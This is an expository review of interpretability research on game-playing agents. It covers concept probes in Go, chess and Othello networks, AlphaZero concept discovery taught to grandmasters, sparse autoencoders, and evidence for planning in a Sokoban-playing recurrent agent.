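Code can't define every concept that players use. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used comments that volunteers wrote while reviewing about 10,000 Go games for other players. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term. They tested two networks. One was from ELF OpenGo, an agent similar to AlphaZero that learned by reinforcement learning, and the other had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games.

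Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a position whose comment contains the word higher than one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a piece approaching a corner, scored 0.91 for both agents. "Ko", a repeated capture, scored 0.86 for the reinforcement-learning agent and 0.80 for the imitator, while "force" scored only 0.58 for both. Across all the words, the two agents' scores had a correlation of 0.97.

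The close match supports the view that an agent can develop representations that fit human terms without copying human moves. However, some words may be easier to predict from any reasonable description of the board. Tomlin and colleagues found that Go terms were generally more predictable than ordinary words, and more predictable from the trained imitator than from an untrained copy. Yet the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above real Go terms such as "wall" and "eye". The researchers think it probably occurs alongside certain Go concepts, and a similar correlation could affect a chess probe.

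### When the network has its own version of a concept

Newer versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network, which researchers can compare directly with the engine's hand-written scores. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, found that each score was easier to predict from the first layer's output than from the network's input. But a weighted sum of the scores explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

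King safety was among the worst matches, even though the network seemed to judge attacks on the king better than the hand-written code did. The code often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. A low probe score can therefore mean that the network's version of a concept is better than the researcher's. This could also explain AlphaZero's low score for threats.

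A network might also move away from human concepts as it processes a position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applied three probing methods to a chess transformer, the type of network used in language models. With all three, human concepts were easy to detect in the early layers and harder to detect in the deeper ones. The paper interprets this as a tension between playing well and being understandable to people. Results from AlphaZero only partly match this pattern, since accuracy dropped with depth for some concepts but stayed level for most and kept rising for mate threats.

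### Does high accuracy mean a concept matters?

The most direct challenge to the AlphaZero method is to retrain a network without a concept. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) did this with Stockfish's network for six concepts. For one of them, they removed every position in which only one side had two bishops from the training data. They then played each retrained version against the normal one in 9,000 games. The loss of playing strength, measured in Elo rating points, shows how much the concept mattered.

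The accuracy of linear probes is a rough guide to a concept's importance, but a poor way to rank concepts that score about the same. Across all six concepts, probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the strength the network lost without the concept. Accuracy was highest for the concept that mattered most, having a queen when the opponent has none, and lowest for a deliberately pointless one, having five pawns on dark squares. But the network lost 21.7 points without the concept of the bishop pair and only 10.0 without the equivalent concept for knights, even though probes on the normal network predicted the two with almost the same accuracy.

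Pálsson and Björnsson found a better guide to how much a concept matters to playing strength by comparing the accuracy of probes on the normal network with that of probes on the version that had never seen the concept. The drop in accuracy correlated with the loss of strength at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural-network probes. Six concepts are too few to measure such correlations precisely, and removing positions may also have kept the network from learning other useful things. Stockfish's network is also much shallower than AlphaZero's, so the correlations may not hold for AlphaZero.

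## Can concepts be found that nobody named in advance?

Probes can only find concepts that someone has already defined. If AlphaZero evaluates positions using a pattern that no chess player has described, nobody can write the labels that a probe needs. The later layers may contain such patterns, since probes for human concepts mostly stopped improving beyond the network's middle layers.

Unsupervised methods find structure in the activations first, and people name it afterwards. One such method, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), separated coins from buzzsaws in the CoinRun agent. McGrath and colleagues also applied it to AlphaZero and found several factors that people could interpret. But a factor only counts as a concept once a person recognises something in it, which favours familiar ideas. NMF also finds the factors that best reconstruct the activations, which aren't necessarily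 the ones that determine which move AlphaZero plays.

### Comparing good and bad lines of play

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. It started from AlphaZero's search, which explores many continuations of a game and prefers some to others. These preferences provide examples of good and bad lines of play without any human labels. The final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge", meaning something that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant, so a concept needn't have a name.

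The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart in strength, preferred different moves. In such positions, the stronger version had probably learned something late in training. For each position, they took the line that AlphaZero's search chose and a line that it rated lower. Let *z*⁺ₜ be a layer's activations at step *t* of the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ its activations at the same step of the poorer line. They then looked for the vector *v* that minimises

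|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … , such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

The inequality has to hold by some margin, since otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it. Suppose a layer has three activations, and subtracting the poorer line's activations from the chosen line's gives (1, 2, 0) after the first move and (−1, 2, 1) after the second. With a margin of 1, the solution is *v* = (0, 0.5, 0). The first activation gets zero weight because it is higher for the chosen line after the first move but lower after the second. The third gets zero weight because the second activation is enough to meet the margin.

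A good plan may also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, so the researchers reversed the inequality for these cases. They skipped pairs of lines that scored about equally in the search, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branch off from the chosen one at later moves, so that fewer accidental solutions would satisfy all the conditions.

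To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from grandmasters' games. They counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the last of the main layers, AlphaZero's positions covered 8,269 directions and the human ones 7,857. In a layer of the policy head, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. In the raw inputs, they were 728 and 730, so the difference arises inside the network. The differences are small, however, and an extra direction isn't necessarily a concept.

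A layer with 16,384 activations has so many possible directions that one will usually satisfy a modest number of inequalities. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of a concept, and the case for these concepts depends on the researchers' later work.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities held. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

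A weak player may improve after studying any strong player's moves, so a control group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the prototypes improved much more on new prototypes than the control group did. After 50 passes through a small set, they matched a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. But they also did better than the control group on random positions. The prototypes were therefore good teaching material in general, and only part of the improvement can be due to a particular concept.

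The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, then from the same number of directions for AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 175 of every 10,000 original vectors passed both filters.

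The novelty score is objective, but it measures something narrower than whether an idea is new to people. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely comes up in games, or AlphaZero might combine familiar ideas in unusual positions. Schut and colleagues accept that any new chess concept will probably relate to known ones.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first looked for the best move in each puzzle, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer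 counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In a puzzle for one of the concepts, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four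 puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of the pieces, but they admit that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. They also compared the concept's vector with those of labelled concepts and found a positive link to White's control of space. Neither the description nor the link is enough for a reader to tell whether a new position is an example of the concept.

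### What a study without a control group can show

Every player improved, but they all had the same kind of lesson. No comparison group saw AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, and no player was tested on concepts they hadn't studied. The players may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned that the solutions tend to be strange-looking moves and searched for those. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but argue that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why one player solved none of the first 12 puzzles.

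The puzzles in the third phase may also have been easier. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance differences could be large. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because the results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, those results give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, compared with about seven using the reported standard error.

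The study is still evidence that some of the world's best players can choose moves closer to AlphaZero's after studying a few of its lines, but it is much weaker evidence that they learned the concepts the vectors stand for. A better test would give half the players prototypes of one concept and the other half random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the researchers did with the student networks. The researchers call their result only a "proof of concept".

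Even a controlled study would provide little evidence about whether AlphaZero uses these vectors. The lesson consisted of positions and moves, and positions could be instructive even if the vector used to select them had no effect inside the network.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Comparing lines of play requires a search that ranks them, which most agents don't have. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only activations. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using few of them at a time. If *x* is a list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

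*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where each *d*ᵢ is a direction of length 1, each *f*ᵢ says how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. The first layer of the SAE computes the *f*ᵢ from *x* and sets negative results to zero. The second adds up the directions. Training adjusts both layers to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … ).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity, and the researcher sets its strength with λ. Suppose a layer has two activations, *x* = (3, 4), and *b* is zero. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE needs activities of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), an activity of 5 in that one feature rebuilds *x* exactly, so the penalty is smaller. A dictionary can contain many more directions than the layer has activations, because a network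 may represent extra concepts with overlapping directions, as long as few of those concepts occur together.

This objective doesn't refer to human concepts, so researchers look at the inputs that most activate a feature and try to name it, as they do with single channels. A low error means that the dictionary describes the activations well, but other dictionaries may too, and researchers normally don't know which features the network really has.

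### Tests where some features are known

In a board game, researchers know some of the features a network ought to have. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this to test SAEs on two networks, one for chess and one for Othello, each trained to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Neither was trained with rewards, and the chess network learned from 16 million human games, so human concepts inside it would be less surprising than in AlphaZero. But linear probes can read the whole board from both networks' activations, so an SAE that describes those activations well should find the pieces.

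The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3". Board reconstruction measures how well the features together recover the real board, using every feature that is right at least 95% of the time when it signals a piece on a square. The table gives the best scores.

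| Method | Coverage: chess | Coverage: Othello | Reconstruction: chess | Reconstruction: Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The SAEs captured much of the board state but split it into different features than a person would. A feature that responds to a knight on f3 only when certain pawns are beside it is a reliable sign of the knight, but misses most other positions with a knight there. Several such features together can reconstruct the board even though none of them means "knight on f3". Some features were more abstract, such as one that responded when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Many others reflected only superficial properties of the text, such as the presence of a particular symbol.

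The SAEs also did worse than the probes at reconstruction, so they missed some of the information in the activations. The usual measures of an SAE, which are how well it rebuilds the activations and how few features it uses, can fail to reveal such differences. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features were equally good by those measures, but the larger ones did better on both of the new scores.

Karvonen and colleagues concede that their scores depend on a list they wrote themselves, so an SAE that found a genuine concept nobody had thought of would get no credit for it. Researchers may also use such scores to choose an SAE's settings. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of an Othello network, used coverage and board reconstruction as two of four scores for finding the best settings for each type of SAE. It then compared all the types at a target of about 219 active features, the average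 across those settings. Labels therefore influenced how many features the SAEs could use, even though the features came from unlabelled activations.

### Sparse autoencoders on agents trained by reward

Results from an actual agent were less encouraging. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an SAE on the last of their agent's three main layers. This SAE had a fixed limit of eight active features instead of a penalty. Some of its features signalled the agent's next move, but the researchers found that individual channels already did the same. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for how well each method picks out the moments when the agent takes a given action.

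| Action | Single channel | SAE feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 91.7 | 84.1 | 91.7 |
| Down | 88.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

The SAE features scored lower mostly because they missed cases. When the feature for "left" was active, it was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the channel. But it detected only 63.2% of the moves to the left, compared with 84.6% for the channel. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that, for these features, the SAE "actually worsened interpretability". They also found three other readable features in the SAE, but channels already represented those. These results come from one SAE on one layer, so other settings might have worked better. Later work on the same kind of network went back to labelling the channels directly.

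The SAE was still useful because it showed the researchers where to look. The agent's final stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so they replaced it with a simple rule that combines the probes' readings for each action across the board. This rule agreed with the original stage 83% of the time, and the network used it to solve 59 of 480 levels that were larger in both dimensions than any it had trained on. This is good evidence that the signals contain most of the agent's decision about its next move.

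Probes did not explain the network either. One probe predicted which box the agent would push next with an F1 score of 74.2%. But when the researchers changed the activations so that the probe indicated another box, the agent pushed that box next only 5.5% of the time. A probe for the directions in which boxes would move had an F1 score of 86.4%, and using it to change a box's direction worked 43.7% of the time. That figure includes attempts to make the agent push boxes in directions that would have ruined the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success, the figure rose to 77.8%. They conclude that probes and SAEs together were not enough to work out the network's full algorithm.

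*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on a much simpler task, the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees nine objects and has to put each into one of four buckets. A hidden rule assigns a bucket to each shape, and the only feedback is whether a move is accepted. The two possible rules in this version never assigned a shape to the same bucket, so one move was enough to show which rule applied. The agent first learned to imitate a script and then trained by reward. In the paper's example games, it tried one rule and switched to the other if its first move was rejected.

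The researchers trained an SAE on the agent's activations and matched its features to the chosen shape and the chosen bucket. For each concept, they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8, meaning the concept was present at least 80% of the time the feature was active. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in 100% of those involving a given bucket.

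These recall figures overstate how well the features match the concepts. When any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time. The equivalent precision for shapes was 72.2%. A group's precision can be lower than that of any feature in it because the features' errors add up. Suppose five features are each active ten times, on the same eight correct decisions and on two wrong ones of their own. Each has a precision of 0.8, but the group is active on eight correct decisions and ten wrong ones, a precision of about 0.44. The SAE had thousands of features for 256 activations, so a large group can cover a concept without any one feature representing it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that combining features in this way can hide redundancy.

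Their training objective also rewarded the SAE for using its features to predict the agent's action scores. The chosen shape and bucket are parts of the action, so it isn't surprising that the features reflected them. A more interesting feature was active at the start of an episode, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This looks like a first guess at the rule. But the description is based on the 64 decisions that activated the feature most strongly, and the researchers did not change the feature to see whether the agent would guess differently.

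### Agents with a built-in concept layer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building an agent that must base its actions on a set of concepts. The Pong agents that relied on the enemy's paddle worked this way, using quantities that people had named beforehand. Two systems from 2026 learn their concepts without labels.

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7×7 board, then grouped each agent's activations into 64 clusters. A new policy received only the number of the current position's cluster. For the agent trained with the PPO algorithm, this new policy beat the Go program GnuGo in 99.1% of games, about as often as the original agent. Replacing the cluster number with another one changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The new policy has no other information about the position, so its choice must depend on the number, and the trials only measured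 how often two clusters lead to different moves. They therefore don't prove Pravetz's claim that the concepts cause the agent's behaviour.

Pravetz also replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a particular cluster was active. For cluster C16, which covered 15.4% of positions, the share of games won fell from 100% to 51.8%. For C47, which covered 33.0%, it fell only to 90.6%. So a good move seems to matter a lot in C16 positions. The result doesn't show what those positions have in common, and the clusters are labeled only by number. The clusters also depend on the random starting point of the clustering. Across three starts, the groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.214, on a scale where unrelated groupings score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

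Winning is also a poor test of the concepts in this game. Another agent, trained to imitate GnuGo, put every position into a single cluster, so its concept layer contained no information about the board. The policy built on that layer still won 98% of its games. When Pravetz tried the same procedure on Breakout, the agents played no better than chance.

The other system, ELV, is for teams of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a foraging task and battles in the video game StarCraft. Each agent turns its history of observations into a fixed number of concept vectors and uses them to compute the value of each possible action. A separate decoder has to rebuild the agent's observation from the same vectors, which is meant to tie the concepts to things in the game.

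With only eight concepts, the team did much worse in one of the harder battles. The full system won more than 90% of the time there, but without an extra reward for reaching situations where its concepts were hard to predict, it got stuck on poor strategies. These experiments show that parts of the design help the team win, but they don't test whether the concepts are labeled correctly, because wrong labels would not have changed the results.

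Sun and colleagues chose the labels by measuring how much the decoder's output for each part of the observation, such as the state of a particular enemy, changed with each concept. They then matched each part to a different concept to make the total change as large as possible. This procedure assigns a label even when no concept fits well, or when one concept is the best match for several parts. It also measures how the decoder uses a concept, which may differ from how the agent uses it to value its actions.

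In one battle, "Concept 9" was labeled with a particular enemy unit and became much more active as the team began a counter-attack. The researchers interpret this as a shared focus on a target. A direct test would be to artificially increase Concept 9's activation at another moment and see whether the agents attack that enemy.

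## Does the Sokoban agent form plans?

Researchers have run this kind of direct test on agents that play Sokoban. They changed activations that seemed to represent a future box push, then checked whether the agent made that push.

### The game and the agent

A Sokoban player moves up, down, left or right around a walled board and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the experiments use Boxoban, a collection of generated 8×8 levels divided into unfiltered (the easiest), medium and hard sets.

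Engineers usually get an agent to plan by giving it a model of the game and a search procedure. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) instead built a flexible network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), and used ordinary model-free training so that it could learn to plan if planning helped. The best-studied version has three recurrent layers (layers with a memory) and makes three passes through them before every move. Each pass feeds the last layer's output back into the first, so a single move can draw on nine layers of computation in sequence.

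The first sign of planning was that the agent plays better when it has to wait before moving. Researchers hold it still for the first few moves of a level, called thinking steps, while the network keeps running. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent, six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. The agent could be using the extra time to work out a plan, but the network could also just need time to carry information across the board, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the agent plans.

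Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside their agent, which had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels. They tested each of their three conditions for planning separately. They used probes to test whether the agent forms plans, examined how those plans change to test whether it evaluates them, and used interventions to test whether the plans influence what it does.

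### Reading future moves from single squares

For each square, the probes predicted the two concepts defined earlier: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. For most squares, neither event happens again, so a probe that always predicted NEVER would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes. A probe that always predicts NEVER scores only about 0.2.

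They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. One kind of probe used the activations at a single square, and the other used those in the 3×3 patch around it. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the raw board. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Probe reads from | Agent's approach: one square | Agent's approach: 3×3 patch | Box push: one square | Box push: 3×3 patch |
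|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The single-square comparison is easy to beat, because one square of the raw board shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The wider patch gives stronger evidence. It doubled the scores on the raw board but added much less to the scores on the network, because the network has already gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerns. These scores can't be used to tell whether that result is the agent's own intention or just the push that any sensible player would make, since no probe in the comparison was given the whole board.

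The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left on the next step and up on the one after. They trained probes on an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan as a map, with a direction on each square and no explicit order. This negative result also shows that the method doesn't confirm every hypothesis it is used to test.

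### How the plan develops

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the corresponding squares, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from one pass to the next, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until they met. Several could grow during the same pass.

Some routes also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to a nearby target. Pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind the box to finish pushing it or reached another box further on. A few passes later, the arrows showed a longer route for the box. In another level, the arrows first showed two boxes going to the same target, then changed the route of the one that could go to another target.

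The arrows still joined boxes to targets on boards with five or six boxes, although the agent had trained only with four. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in three of five examples. Routes even formed on boards without an agent, where nothing could move. On some of those boards the plan later disappeared, and the researchers don't know why.

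These examples were selected, and many come from levels designed to make the plan easy to see, but two measurements support them. When the researchers gave the agent five thinking steps (15 passes) at the start of 1,000 episodes, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate over those passes. The researchers also built 80 levels in which one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target right away blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

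The arrows suggest the reason. During the thinking steps, the path for the agent grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached the corridor's entrance. The agent therefore needs longer to calculate its move when the relevant fact is further away. A search would behave like this, but so would any process that passes information from square to square.

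### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In the first type, the agent could walk along either route to the area with the boxes. In the second, it could push one box along either route to its target. They drew 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it, for 200 levels per type. Without interference, the agent took the short route.

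The researchers added the probe's vector for NEVER to every square of the short route, at every step. They also added the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent had set off along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five sets of vectors, with the standard deviation for the random ones.

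| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 (± 32.7) | 56.2 | 31.5 (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 (± 36.8) | 72.7 | 30.9 (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 (± 37.9) | 80.6 | 4.1 (± 5.4) |

The probe vectors did better in every layer, but the random vectors did surprisingly well. Their success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five random sets must have diverted the agent in most levels. A strong enough disturbance on the short route can probably drive the agent off it, whatever the vector means, and these levels have only one other route. When the researchers left out the NEVER vectors, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route, so the 98.8% depends heavily on closing the short route. The best evidence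 that the agent follows a stored plan is the result for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

A further experiment is harder to explain as disturbance, because it made the agent play better. The researchers built 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. When they added vectors for the agent stepping into the corridor, for the box moving out of the way, or for both, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the vector for the agent's step worked very well, while the vector for the box's push did no better than a random one.

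Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes on each copy and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve only with five thinking steps. Copies with more accurate probes gained more from thinking. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent uses these concepts to plan. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, since many abilities improve together early in training and would correlate even if one didn't depend on the other.

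### Why a second study found weaker effects

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same question at the same time. Their agent had the same design but trained for 2 billion steps, and their probes read all three layers at a square together. On hard levels, the probe for box directions predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the plan was harder. The table, from the 2025 revision of their study, shows the percentage of interventions that changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

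| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to push | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The results for boxes are fairly close to those of Bush and colleagues, but the figure for the agent's own path is 7.1%, compared with their more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from the levels. Bush and colleagues made sure that the route they were promoting would also solve the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues sampled 24,000 cases from hard levels, where taking a different direction often leads to failure. For example, their agent resisted pushing a box against a wall if it would later have to get the box off that wall. The best-case figure allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works, though it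 also gives each case three chances.

The interventions differed too. Bush and colleagues added each vector once, whatever the activations already were. Taufeeque and colleagues added just enough of the vector *p* to raise the score *p* · *h* to a chosen level α:

*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *p* · *h*)/|*p*|².

Suppose |*p*|² is 6 and the current score is 5. Adding *p* once raises the score to 11, while reaching α = 30 takes 25/6, or about 4.2, copies of *p*. If the score starts at −7, it takes about 6.2 copies. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero, and they say this more precise edit was necessary to see any effect on hard levels. However, they changed only the square where the box or agent stood at that moment, while Bush and colleagues changed the whole short route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the untouched squares still held the old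 plan, which conflicted with the new one.

The two groups also measured success differently. Bush and colleagues required the agent to complete the level by the long route, which is a demanding test, but their levels offered only two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues scored single moves in positions where the agent might have many options. The two agent probes may also target different concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues say their probe predicts the direction in which the agent leaves a square, but they call it the same as the earlier probe, which predicts the direction in which the agent arrives. Bush and colleagues had tested both and found the direction of departure harder to read from a single square.

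Taufeeque and colleagues ran a small test that largely reconciles the results. On a simple level with one box and two equally good paths, their agent probe steered the agent down the chosen path. It had less influence on levels with more possible routes, where the box probe worked better. They conclude that the agent follows its plan for the boxes first and uses the plan for its own movements as secondary guidance. This fits the first study, where the agent's path was easiest to influence on levels in which either path led to the same pushes. The 98.8% and the 7.1% can therefore both be right, but neither is a general measure of how much the agent relies on the concept.

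The agent also keeps revising plans that researchers impose on it. On an almost empty board, the researchers directed a box for four steps, and the agent followed their directions. As soon as they stopped, it worked out a shorter route and switched to it.

### Pacing and larger levels

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent, which can't stand still, sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points of reward for every step. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps. They call this behaviour pacing and argue that training encourages it because the extra steps give the network time to improve its plan before making a push it can't undo.

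Several experiments support the idea that the agent moves in cycles to gain time to think. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 further steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same.

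The probes give more direct evidence. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box probe was 51.1% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not pacing. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. Some of the faster improvement would probably appear even if pacing didn't help, because a poor plan has more room to improve and the researchers matched the steps by time but not by plan quality. The evidence from replacing the cycles doesn't have this problem.

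The agent may pace without deciding to stop and think. A probe for detecting cycles in the agent's movement had an F1 score of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, which suggests that the network doesn't clearly represent that it is pacing. Training may have favoured harmless movements while the plan was incomplete. Extra time to think doesn't always help. In one level, thinking steps led the agent to fill the targets in a less efficient order.

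If the agent has learned a method for making plans, rather than memorised responses to 8×8 boards, the method should work on boards of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues had made the network play on larger boards by replacing the agent's final stage with a rule based on probes. In the revised study, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, and 38 of 203 that were larger in one. One of the levels took 128 thinking steps. But the method has a limit. On a set of long but straightforward zigzag levels, the network succeeded up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, however long it had to think.

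### Is the agent searching?

Both groups conclude that the agent has plans and acts on them, but they disagree about how it forms them. Bush and colleagues describe a parallel form of bidirectional search, in which routes grow from both the start and the goal until they meet. This method suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points. Bush and colleagues also argue that the network's map of future pushes acts as a learned, implicit model of the game, since it predicts where the boxes will go.

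Taufeeque and colleagues use a stricter definition of search: the agent has to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their outcomes, and choose the best. They saw plans change, but found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same moment or compared their values. They concluded that the agent doesn't search, but described their confidence as low.

One of their reasons was that they couldn't find a value for each plan. Probes on a whole layer predicted the output of the value function with an *R*² of at least 97.7%, but these probes may only have been counting the squares the agent was going to step on, a number that largely determines its remaining reward. Probes on single squares had an *R*² between 41.0% and 79.2%, and nothing in their output looked like a separate value for each plan. The researchers also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm,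 and found that the number of positions A* had to examine was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the agent needed.

The comparison with A* is weak evidence, because an agent that searched from both ends at once would struggle with different levels than A* does. The missing values are stronger evidence, but the network could compare plans by some other quantity, as Taufeeque and colleagues accept. The arrows can't settle the question either, because a probe makes only one prediction per square. If the network held two plans that pushed the same box in different directions, the arrows would show only one of them.

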